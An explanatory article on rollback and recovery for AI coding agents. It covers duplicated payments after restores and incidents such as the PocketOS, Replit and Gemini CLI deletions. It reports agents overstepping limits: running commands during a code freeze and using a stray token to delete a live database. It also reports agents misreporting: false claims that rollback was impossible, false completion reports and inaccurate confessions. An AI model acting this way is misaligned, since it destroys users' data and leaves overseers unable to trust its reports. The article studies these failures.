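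Saving more of the system helped. E2B, which saves a whole virtual computer including its memory, had no cases of missing or mismatched internal parts, although half of its runs still went differently the second time. Cline, which lets users restore files and conversation separately, combined parts from different moments in 72% of its runs. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the systems, because the systems save at different times.

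Even a complete and consistent checkpoint can be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a checkpoint may contain a document that had already failed a check, or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Cline advises users to return to the last good checkpoint, but they first have to work out which one that is. Some saved text also changes meaning over time. In agents' saved work, Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 expressions, such as "now" and "current state", that depended on conditions outside the checkpoint. If an agent is restored on Friday from a checkpoint saved on Monday, it could take "now" to mean Friday.

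According to *Always-On Agents*, when agents with lasting memory delete a stored fact, they often keep the summaries they made from it. An agent may therefore still act on a false customer record after a user removes it from the agent's memory.

### Actions that happen twice

Restoring files from a checkpoint can't recall a message, return a payment or make someone forget a secret. A disclosure may not change any files. If an agent reads a password and sends it to a website, every file in the project stays the same, and a comparison with the last checkpoint shows nothing to restore.

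If Claude Code has recorded no file edits since the chosen point, its menu offers to restore the conversation but not the code. If the agent only ran commands or sent messages in that time, restoring the conversation removes those actions from its context but leaves their effects in place. The agent may then repeat the actions because it has no record of them.

Payment services have a standard defence against accidental repeats. The sender attaches a unique reference to each request, and if the same reference arrives twice, the service pays only once. This works for ordinary programs because they resend the same request after a failure. A language model writes the request again from the beginning and may create a new reference. Zheng and colleagues describe what can follow:

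1. The software saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent creates a reference and sends $500 to Bob.
3. A later step crashes, and the software restores the checkpoint.
4. The agent has no record of the payment, so it creates another reference and sends $500 again.
5. The bank treats this as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000.

In a test with a simulated bank, Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, paid twice in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. A more careful agent might prevent the duplicate by looking up recent payments before sending money, but nothing in the restored conversation would suggest that it needed to.

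If a checkpoint contains a manager's single-use approval, restoring the checkpoint also gives that approval back to the agent, even if the agent has already used it. A simulated approval service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted both attempts to reuse one. When the service kept a list of used approvals, it rejected the repeats.

Zheng and colleagues also collected problem reports about 12 agent systems. All 12 had complaints about tool actions and their side effects, including emails that CrewAI resent and repeated charges in n8n. None of the systems guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once. The reports show that repeated actions happen outside the laboratory, but they don't measure how often rollback causes them, because some concern retries or duplicate runs instead of restored checkpoints.

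Recovery can fail whether the software records an action before or after the agent takes it. If the record comes second, a crash between the two steps leaves no record, and the agent may repeat the action. If the record comes first, a crash leaves a record of an action that never happened, and the agent may skip it. Wu, Li and colleagues built 96 test cases with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and made each one fail between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. The rates are so high because the researchers timed every crash to fall between the steps, which would rarely happen in ordinary use.

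A better solution is for the software, instead of the model, to create a reference for each intended payment and store it outside the checkpoint, where a restore can't erase it. A restored agent would then send the old reference, and the bank would recognise the payment. This requires a service that checks references. Ordinary email doesn't, so the sender's software would need its own log of what it has sent.

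Zheng and colleagues propose such a log for all irreversible actions. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. It would return the recorded result for a repeat and require the agent to start a separate branch for a request that really differed. They haven't yet built or tested this system, and the second model could misjudge a request. For example, a second identical payment to the same supplier might be a mistake, or it might be for a separate invoice.

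### Copies that disappear with the original

Gemini CLI keeps its checkpoints in the user's home folder, and Cursor also stores its checkpoints on the user's computer. An agent that can run any command with the user's permissions could therefore delete a project and its checkpoints together, for instance by clearing the home folder. A sandbox that keeps the agent out of the checkpoint folder would prevent this.

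Organisations face the same danger when one set of credentials controls both a database and its backups, because having several copies helps much less if one command can reach all of them. The National Cyber Security Centre's advice on protecting backups from ransomware also applies here.

Shared access can decide whether review is still worthwhile. Let s be the share of harmful actions that also destroy the saved copy, and let f be the chance that a surviving copy fails for some other reason. The chance of recovery is then

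r = (1 − s)(1 − f).

If f is 2% and the agent can never reach the copy, r is 98%. In the earlier example of a $5 review, that is high enough to justify dropping the review. If 5% of harmful actions also destroy the copy, r falls to about 93%, which is slightly too low to justify dropping it.

A copy can also expire before anyone needs it. Suppose a user has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a mistake on each day after it happens. The user would notice about 96% of mistakes within Claude Code's 30-day limit, but only 10% before a database service that keeps one day of history deleted the old version. People often notice obvious errors, such as a missing table, within minutes, but a slightly wrong price or a few altered customer records can go unnoticed for months.

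Even a current copy in a safe place may not restore properly, and the only reliable way to find out is to try restoring it. The Cursor user with 69 checkpoint folders, for example, had no ordinary way to use the data saved in them. A trial restore would also show whether the user has the authority to write the data back and how long the process takes.

Published research provides little guidance on how often recovery works. None of the 27 works with rollback in the survey *Always-On Agents* reported how often recovery succeeded, how much it lost, or how much time and computing it took, while 269 works in the survey dealt with retrieving stored information. The figure of 27 is approximate. When two people independently classified a sample of 236 works, at least one of them found rollback in 19, but both found it in only 11.

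Database engineers have long set targets for how much recent work a recovery may lose and how long it may take. Researchers could report the same two measures for agents, along with the share of recoveries that succeed. Until they do, users can only learn r by measuring it on their own systems.

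## What happened when users counted on a recovery that failed?

Relying on recovery means giving an agent more access or less supervision because you expect to be able to restore the data. When an agent deletes data and the backup fails, the failure alone doesn't show that having a backup had made the owner careless, since an organisation can have poor backups simply because nobody thought about them.

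### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database. The fullest account is founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. He describes the following sequence:

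1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a rehearsal version of the live system, when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets one program control another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
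4. It used the token to send Railway a single delete command. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and its backups disappeared with it.

Cursor supplied the agent, and Railway, a separate company, stored the data. Some later reports confuse the two. For example, the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) describes Cursor as Railway's product.

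Crane says he created the token only to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could delete anything. According to him, every Railway token gives full control. Railway disputes this in its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. The two accounts therefore agree that the token allowed far more than its purpose required, and that Crane could easily have missed this.

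Crane also denies leaving the agent to work alone. In an X post quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, he wrote that the agent was in plan mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. One commenter accused Crane of lying, while others reported seeing agents edit files in similar modes. Crane also points out that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of plan mode. If he is right about the mode, he had chosen a fairly restrictive setting.

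Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked. Several commenters objected that a model writes such an explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what led to the command. The explanation fits the rest of the account, since the agent was working on staging, but it is weaker evidence than the command itself.

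The commenters mostly blamed Crane. He had kept a powerful credential where an agent could read it and had no recent copy of the data with a second provider. Others thought Railway shared the blame, because a host should expect customers to delete things by mistake. Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as an apparent admission of some responsibility.

### Where the backups were, and what came back

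Crane wrote on Hacker News that PocketOS had "trusted the backups of a heavily used infrastructure company". He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." But Railway had warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", though Crane considers that line buried. He concluded that Railway kept the backups inside the volume they were meant to protect, and that the newest copy he could still use was three months old.

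Railway says customers can schedule their own backups, and that it also keeps "disaster backups" of everyone's data at another site in case of a hardware failure or natural disaster. According to Abdelwahab, the delete command also applied to PocketOS's scheduled backups, which made them "look unavailable" in the customer's dashboard.

Crane was wrong twice about whether he could recover his data. Before the deletion, he expected Railway's backups to protect him. Afterwards, he thought three months of data might be gone for good, but Railway still had a copy. Because of the second mistake, he restored the three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

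On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" back. Neither said exactly which copy Railway used. It could have been a disaster backup or one of the scheduled backups that had vanished from the dashboard.

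If the restore took half an hour, most of the delay came from reaching someone who could do it. Crane wrote that he had publicly notified Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a reply from Cooper. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On Sunday, Crane praised Cooper for stepping in "the moment he found out". Crane's statements about Cooper are hard to reconcile, and Railway's post doesn't explain the delay. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was hard to recover from because PocketOS itself had no authority to restore the data.

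A recovery that works can still cost a lot if it is slow. The earlier worked example assumed that restoring costs $50. Suppose that the business also loses $200 for every hour it waits, so that the cost of a recovery that takes t hours is

c = 50 + 200t.

In that example, a $5 review was worth making whenever a harmful action would cost more than $625 after recovery. With these figures, a harmful action costs more than $625 once restoring takes about three hours, even if recovery never fails. A 30-hour wait costs $6,050, more than half of the $10,000 the business would lose with no recovery. PocketOS got its data back, but that didn't undo the disruption to its customers that Saturday.

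The case also shows how much rollback can help. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API, which software uses, took effect immediately. If the API had had the same delay, Crane could have cancelled the deletion within minutes of noticing it. Railway extended the delay to the API that week and now also delays deleting backups.

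The difference between the two routes could mislead even a careful user. Someone who had deleted a volume in the dashboard, changed their mind and recovered it would have good reason to think that Railway's deletions were reversible, but this wouldn't be true of deletions made by their agent. Crane doesn't mention making this mistake, but it is an easy one to make with any service that offers undo only in the interface for people.

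### The Challenge and a disputed agent

The second case is much less certain. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a finished season of *The Challenge*, a reality competition on the Swedish broadcaster TV4, was gone about a month before its premiere. According to a summary of that report, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources said that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. The agent had reportedly deleted the whole project, with no way to recreate it, and many hundreds of days of work were lost.

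TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" that day but said it didn't know of any AI involvement. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) already treated the claim as disputed. Two days later, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reported that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup. TV4 then investigated and concluded that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

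"Human error" could include giving an agent too much access, but TV4 ruled this out by denying that AI played any part. TV4 and the production company, Mastiff, may prefer an explanation that makes them look less reckless. Still, a named executive and an internal investigation are better evidence than unnamed sources, unless Aftonbladet's sources provide more evidence. The case is best treated as a failed backup that may have had nothing to do with agents.

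The accounts also differ on how much was lost. The editing was lost, but TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that "the raw material is there", so the editors could cut the season again. The premiere moved to 2027.

Editing the season again from raw footage repeats the lost work instead of restoring it. Crane did something similar when he rebuilt bookings from payment records. In both cases, the most useful material had been kept for another purpose, and how much people could rebuild depended on what was left. Footage can be cut again, but a payment record might not show that a rental customer had phoned to change a booking.

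None of these reports describes what Mastiff or TV4 believed about the backup before it failed. Whoever set it up presumably expected it to work, but it is unknown whether that expectation affected who or what could use the server.

### A rescue that didn't apply to the next customer

After hearing about the PocketOS recovery, at least one other Railway customer hoped for the same. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer reported running a command that deletes a section of a database and everything in it. The database served a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada, and the customer had not scheduled any backups. The customer cited Railway's post about PocketOS and asked for the same check of the disaster backups.

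The reply called these "two very different scenarios". In the PocketOS case, the agent had deleted a whole volume. Railway treats that as an event in its own infrastructure and keeps a snapshot to reverse it. The customer had deleted data inside a volume that still existed, and such a volume looks healthy to the host because the database correctly executed its owner's commands. A safeguard that restores deleted volumes therefore won't necessarily restore deleted tables.

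The thread shows how easily people can assume that recovery from one kind of loss will work for another, though it isn't evidence about agent permissions because it doesn't mention an agent. The customer took Abdelwahab's post to mean that Railway had rescued PocketOS from its disaster backups "even when the user had no backups configured". Abdelwahab had written only that Railway keeps such backups whether or not a customer schedules any. A developer who reads about a rescue like this before choosing an agent's permissions could draw the same conclusion, and find out too late that the disaster backups don't cover their own mistake.

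### Did trust in recovery widen the permissions?

Showing that someone gave an agent access because they believed they could recover requires evidence that they knew how much access they were giving, already held that belief, and would have given less access without it. None of the three cases provides all of this evidence.

| Case | Knew how much access they gave? | Counted on recovery beforehand? | Would have given less access without it? |
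|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No, according to Crane | Yes, according to Crane | No evidence |
| The Challenge | TV4 says no agent was involved | Not reported | Not reported |
| The Atlantic Canada database | No agent mentioned | Not reported | Not reported |

PocketOS is the closest case, but Crane never knowingly decided to let an agent delete volumes, so he can't have based that decision on having backups. He writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. If that is true, he would have refused the permission even though he trusted the backups, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

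Crane's statements call for some caution because he made them after the loss, while he was blaming both Cursor and Railway and consulting lawyers. He had a reason to stress how much he trusted his suppliers and how little he knew about the token. His trust may also have affected him in ways he didn't notice, such as making him less likely to search the project for stray credentials before starting the agent, but nothing in his account confirms this.

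Crane's later behaviour also doesn't show whether he had relied on his protection when he gave his agents access. A few days after the deletion, he told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish" on AI and would use it every day. By then he knew that the protection was weaker than he had thought, so if he had relied on it, we would expect him to have reduced his agents' access. The interview doesn't mention whether he did, and Railway had since made its deletions reversible, which may have given him less reason to.

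Trust in Railway's backups more plausibly affected whether PocketOS kept other backups. One Hacker News commenter suggested that people see "automatic backups" in a feature list and decide they no longer need to make their own. This would also be risk compensation, but users would be giving up a second copy of their data rather than reviewing less.

A company that makes that choice can easily underestimate how much protection it loses. Suppose its own backup fails 10% of the time, and its host's backup independently fails 5% of the time. If the company keeps both, they fail together only 0.5% of the time. If it drops its own, the failure rate is 5%. The company is still safer than it was before the host offered backups, but dropping its own backup offsets about 47% of the possible improvement. Crane doesn't explain why his newest separate copy was three months old, so PocketOS may not have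 cut back on its own backups because its host offered them.

The evidence that people rely on recovery is better for those who haven't had an accident. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, some developers said they would give agents more autonomy if they could undo the results. Another Hacker News commenter claimed that many people let models work freely on their code "because they know they can restore from backups". So some people treat recovery as a reason to grant permission, and some have lost data when recovery failed, but these incidents don't show that the two groups overlap.

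### Which recoveries make the news?

A few more cases like PocketOS wouldn't answer the question, because failed recoveries are more likely to become public than successful ones. If an agent deletes a file and the user restores it a minute later, nobody writes an article. Crane's post about losing his data had more than 6.8 million views within days. If Railway had restored the database on Friday afternoon, he would probably have had little to post about, even though the agent, the token and the deletion would have been the same.

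Let r be the chance that recovery works, as before. Let a be the chance that a failed recovery becomes public, and b the chance that a successful one does. The share of successes among public cases is then

rb / (rb + (1 − r)a).

Suppose one in ten failed recoveries becomes public, but only one in 10,000 successful ones. If recovery works 95% of the time, about 2% of the public cases will be successes. If it works half the time, about 0.1% will be. Almost all public cases are failures either way, so a reader can't tell an excellent recovery system from a poor one by counting them.

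Selection bias also makes trust in recovery look more harmful than the evidence warrants. Every story about an agent and a failed backup involves an agent with enough access to do serious damage and a backup that didn't work, whether or not the two were related.

If most owners trust their backups, most of the owners in these incidents will also have trusted theirs. For example, if 900 of 1,000 companies trust their backups, and 20% of both those companies and the other 100 give their agents broad access, then trust has no effect on access. If accidents and failed recoveries are equally common among all the companies with broad access, 90% of the incidents will still involve companies that trusted their backups. If trust instead doubles the use of broad access, so that only 10% of the companies without that trust allow it, the share rises only to about 95%. A handful of incidents is too few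 to detect that difference.

Many failures also go unreported, since a company has little to gain from publicizing the loss of customers' data. In the Hacker News thread about PocketOS, a user described asking Railway's own agent to enlarge a database volume. The agent prepared the change for deployment, and the user then found that the data was gone and the volume was moving from Europe to the United States. The user expected "a long night" of restoring services. This is one anonymous account, and it came out only because a more famous deletion had started a discussion. Since failures like this can stay hidden, nobody can assume the true success rate is high just because successes go unreported.

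Even public cases can be recorded with the wrong outcome. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, is dated the day after Crane announced the recovery but lists "significant data loss". AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page describes the deletion from press reports and qualifies it with "reportedly". A researcher who used such summaries to count unrecovered losses could include PocketOS by mistake. Relying on the first reports about *The Challenge* could also lead a researcher to count an agent that may never have existed.

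Hosting companies have better evidence, because their records include the mistakes that customers quietly reversed. Railway could work out how often recovery succeeds by counting how many volumes its customers delete through the API, how many of those deletions they undo within 48 hours, and how many people ask for help after that deadline.

Railway's API change in April 2026, which made deletions reversible, could also help test whether recovery affects permissions. The company could compare the share of customers who created tokens covering their whole account before and after the change. If undo encourages broader permissions, that share should rise. But the PocketOS story may have frightened customers into choosing narrower tokens at the same time, and Railway also planned to make the choice of token clearer. Railway could separate the effect of undo from that of the publicity by comparing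 its customers with those of a similar host that already offered undo, provided it did so before redesigning the page where customers create tokens.

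## What happened when the agent was wrong about recovery?

Agents also make mistakes about recovery. An agent may misidentify valuable data and delete it, or tell the user that data is gone for good when a rollback would restore it. Users have good reason to ask the agent for advice after a deletion, since it has a record of the commands it ran, but they may then act on a wrong answer.

### Replit's rollback worked after all

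In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent several days building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* (2025) describes Lemkin as still fairly positive on the eighth day, although he had already complained that the agent overwrote code and made up data.

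Lemkin had called a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the system, and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. On the ninth day, he found that it had deleted the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. When he asked, the agent confirmed that it had run database commands without permission. Evidently the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and no software enforced it.

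The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he got the data back. Fortune calls this a manual recovery, while Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the mistake. Both descriptions fit if Lemkin started the rollback himself, and Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that he did.

Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverts database changes, and The Stack blames Lemkin for not checking it. But the guide referred to the "entire development environment", so even a careful reader could have doubted that this included a live database. The Stack also points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and considers "production" a grand word for a project he had built quickly to test Replit.

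Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning mode to let users discuss changes without risking their code. Purvis said that the agent had "hallucinated" that restoring was impossible, and that Replit now made it search the documentation before answering. The search should correct general errors about what rollback does. But documentation can't show whether a particular checkpoint exists or contains the missing rows, so the agent would also need to inspect the saved checkpoints.

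### The cost of giving up too early

The Replit agent was too pessimistic about recovery, and Lemkin could have lost data that Replit still had because of its mistake. In the earlier worked example, a harmful action costs $10,000 unless the user recovers from it, and restoring costs $50. Restoring is then worth trying if the chance of success is above 0.5%. Even a user who is 90% sure that the agent is right should try, because a 10% chance of saving $10,000 is worth $1,000. The user should copy the current state first, since a Replit rollback discards everything done after the checkpoint.

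An agent that wrongly says data can't be recovered can also cause the user to lose it permanently. If a database host keeps one day of history, a user who believes the agent and looks for other options for two days will find that the old version has expired.

False pessimism therefore lowers the chance of recovery even when the technology works. With r as before, let w be the chance that the agent wrongly calls recovery impossible, and b the chance that the user believes this and gives up. The chance of actually recovering is

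r(1 − wb).

If r is 98%, w is 10% and b is 50%, the result is about 93%. In the worked example, that is slightly too low to justify dropping a $5 review.

An agent can contradict itself about recovery within a single message. In the forum post *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's Antigravity agent reports that it wiped an entire drive. The agent wrote that disk recovery was the "ONLY way" to get the files back, then suggested that copies were very likely in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage. It also advised turning the computer off at once, which was sensible because continued use can overwrite deleted files.

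Lemkin later told Fortune that understanding AI's false statements better would not have prevented the deletion, but would have led him to challenge what the agent told him afterwards.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the next case to 21 July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code, asked Gemini to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. Gupta published an analysis and filed a bug report with what he presented as the full conversation. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and Vanlightly describe what followed:

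1. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
3. The agent ran a command to move each file. If the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command treats its name as a new name for the file.
4. Each file therefore received the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last file was left.
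5. The agent listed the original folder, found it empty, and reported that this stage was complete.

The agent's check in the last step could not have revealed the problem, because a successful move would also have left the original folder empty. Listing the new folder would have shown that it didn't exist.

When Gupta couldn't find the folder, he asked the agent to reverse its actions. It tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed. Moving files is normally easy to undo, and the agent's plan would have been reversible if the first command had worked. But an inverse action restores the earlier state only if it matches what happened, and moving a file back doesn't undo overwriting it.

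A checkpoint made before the first move could have restored the files, but neither WinBuzzer nor Vanlightly mentions one.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and permission to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. The agent wiped the database within ten minutes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports the incident in Russian, based on the developer's Reddit post.

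The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases through migrations, which are recorded steps for building the tables. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database.

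The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of migrations that didn't include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two disappeared completely.

Antipov's headline attributes the loss to the agent confusing the live database with a test one. That may be right, but the agent could also have known the database was live and not known that Prisma empties the database it uses as the shadow. The word "diff" in the command suggests a comparison that changes nothing. A clearer label on the database would have helped only if the agent had mistaken it for a test database, and the available account doesn't show which mistake the agent made.

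The agent was more accurate about the damage. It interrupted its routine progress reports to check what had happened, then told the developer that the database was destroyed and accepted blame. Most of the content could be restored from backups and data that survived elsewhere, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database. Antipov doesn't mention whether the backups influenced the decision to give the agent direct access.

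### An old copy that led to live files

The September 2026 case began with a routine cleanup. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, and the agent finished most of the work. It still had to rebuild a testing environment, which included updating a mirror, or second copy, of the project.

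Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the agent found the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new one to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script left the junctions intact but followed them and deleted the live project's files.

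The agent had chosen the right folder to delete but was wrong about what it contained. The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. By the developer's analysis, the other 48,218 were live project files. The script took 103 seconds and had finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read its message.

The deletion also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current copy on another server. Claude Code's checkpoints would have been little help, because they don't record changes made by shell commands.

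Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer has since deleted the Reddit post. Gupta's case is easier to examine because he published the conversation.

### Why agents misjudge what they are deleting

An agent knows about a computer only through its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its commands. It has to infer everything else, often from names. A folder called "mirror" probably contains a mirror, and a command called "diff" probably only compares. Such guesses are reasonable and usually correct, so an agent can rely on them for a long time without trouble. The PocketOS agent made a similar guess when it assumed that deleting a volume would affect only the staging environment.

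A program can also interpret a name differently from what the agent intended. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* describes a November 2025 problem report in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~`. The agent later tried to delete that folder, but its command deleted the user's home folder because the shell, the program that runs typed commands, reads an unquoted `~` as the home folder.

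In several of these cases, a simple check could have exposed the mistake before the damage.

| Case | What the agent's command depended on | Check that could have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The new folder existed | List the new folder |
| Opus 5 database | The database was disposable, or the command wouldn't empty it | Compare its address with the live one and read the command's instructions |
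| 48,000 files | Everything inside the mirror belonged to the mirror | Find each folder's real location on the disk |
| Folder named `~` | The shell would treat the symbol as a folder name | Print the full path before deleting it |

The agents could probably have run all of these checks themselves. But an agent has to suspect a problem before it looks for one, and an agent working from a wrong assumption may have no reason to suspect anything.

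One wrong assumption can also lead to others. Vanlightly describes how an agent's picture of a system can drift from the system's real state, and argues that the errors that caused the damage may also make the agent unfit to repair it. After reading the Gemini conversation, Vanlightly wouldn't have wanted that agent to attempt any repair. An August 2026 case supports this concern. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error.

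These failures differ from those that Tang, Li and colleagues studied a year earlier in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025). That paper tested whether models could recognise a risky action and then avoid it, using 328 situations in a simulated environment and older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
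| Knowledge | Recognise the risk in a short description | Over 98% |
| Identification | Recognise the risk in a full record of an agent's actions | 60–88% |
| Execution | Continue the task without taking a risky action | 5–26% |

The execution results overstate how often the models would have acted dangerously in ordinary work, because Tang and colleagues built every test from a run in which an agent had already done something risky, and a model passed only if another model gave its actions the highest safety score. The gap between the three tests is still striking, because they all used the same situations.

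Those models often failed to apply what they knew about risk. In September 2026, by contrast, Claude Code may have known that deleting a project is dangerous but not realised that its script would do so. Knowing more about risks doesn't help an agent that has misidentified its target.

### What is an agent's confession worth?

After each of these deletions, the agent admitted fault, often dramatically. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, rated the disaster 95 out of 100. Gemini described its own "gross incompetence". News reports quoted these statements widely, and readers could easily take them as explanations of what went wrong.

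Commenters' objection to the PocketOS agent's explanation applies here too. A model can read the earlier conversation, but that doesn't mean it can observe the process that produced its earlier commands. A language model could produce the word "panicked" simply because a person might plausibly use it in this situation. Replit's agent also linked its panic to database queries that returned nothing. It may have treated the database as empty or broken, but outsiders can't check without the full record.

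Gemini's confession was partly wrong about what had happened to the files. In the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, copied by frontpage, a reader quotes the agent's statement that it had sent the files "to an unknown location". Gupta found that the files had overwritten one another. A user who believed the agent might have searched the disk for files that no longer existed instead of looking for an older copy.

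Participants in that discussion disagreed about whether to ask an agent for an explanation. One argued that a model can only act out how a person might answer. Another suggested testing this by giving a model an invented record of its own actions and asking why it took them, and predicted that the model would explain choices it had never made. This is an anecdote, not a published experiment, but anyone can try the test.

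A third participant defended the practice because an agent can read a long record much faster than its user. It might notice that a command had failed, or that the software had cut off part of the output. This is a good reason to ask an agent which commands it ran and what each one returned. The user can check those answers against the logs, but can't use the logs to check an agent's claim that it panicked.

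The same caution applies to an agent's statements about recovery. An agent apologising for a catastrophe may describe the loss as total because that is how such apologies are usually written. Gemini called its failure "irreversible", which seems to have been roughly right. Replit's agent was just as discouraging about a database, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

### Do agents take more risks when they can undo mistakes?

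People plan less when actions are easy to undo, and agents might too. Developers usually want an agent to weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of avoiding it. An agent that does this has a reason to check less when it is told about a checkpoint. That would be sensible if the checkpoint covered the action, but harmful if it didn't.

The Replit case provides no evidence of this effect. If the agent deleted the database believing it couldn't be recovered, that belief didn't make it careful. If it first made that claim when Lemkin asked, the claim can't have influenced the deletion.

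Guillemot's *Bad news* (2026) describes an August 2026 case in which an agent wrote a script for deleting files and tested it by trying to delete the developer's home folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, in which parts of a program use the same name for different things. The script deleted nearly everything except the agent's session logs and the temporary files that Guillemot had wanted to remove. Many of the lost files were also on GitHub, and others survived elsewhere, including in those logs.

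Testing a safeguard on a real home folder makes sense only if you expect it to hold. The agent therefore seems to have taken a risk because it relied on a safeguard that didn't work, much as a person might. But the safeguard was meant to block deletions, not undo them, and one case can't show what the agent would have done without it.

Agents can also be right about recovery by luck. In the Hacker News discussion, a user quotes a session in which Claude decided to remove an unused function but deleted the whole file instead. Claude noticed the mistake and ran an undo command in Jujutsu, a version control program. The user considered it the wrong command, but it more or less worked because Claude had just saved a version, as the user had told it to do after every terminal command.

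### Experiments that gave agents a way back

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. The software saves the agent's context and the project's files each time the model makes a decision. If the agent concludes it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The software restores the files and context, then adds the note so the agent doesn't repeat the failed attempt.

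The researchers built a set of 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, it learned only the first requirement that it had failed. They compared four approaches using GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini:

- An agent that simply continued from its current state succeeded on 62% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 34% with GPT-5.4 mini.
- An agent that started again after each failure, with notes from earlier attempts, did better than this with both models.
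- An agent whose actions a safety model reviewed in advance did much worse than the first approach with GPT-5.4 and about the same with GPT-5.4 mini.
- An agent that could rewind did best with both models.

This result gives only limited support for replacing advance review with rollback, because the study measured completed tasks and the share of requirements met in order, not how many harmful actions the review prevented. In a disposable test environment, deleting the wrong file matters only if it makes the task fail. The reviewing model could therefore lose points for blocking useful actions but gain none for preventing harm to anyone's data.

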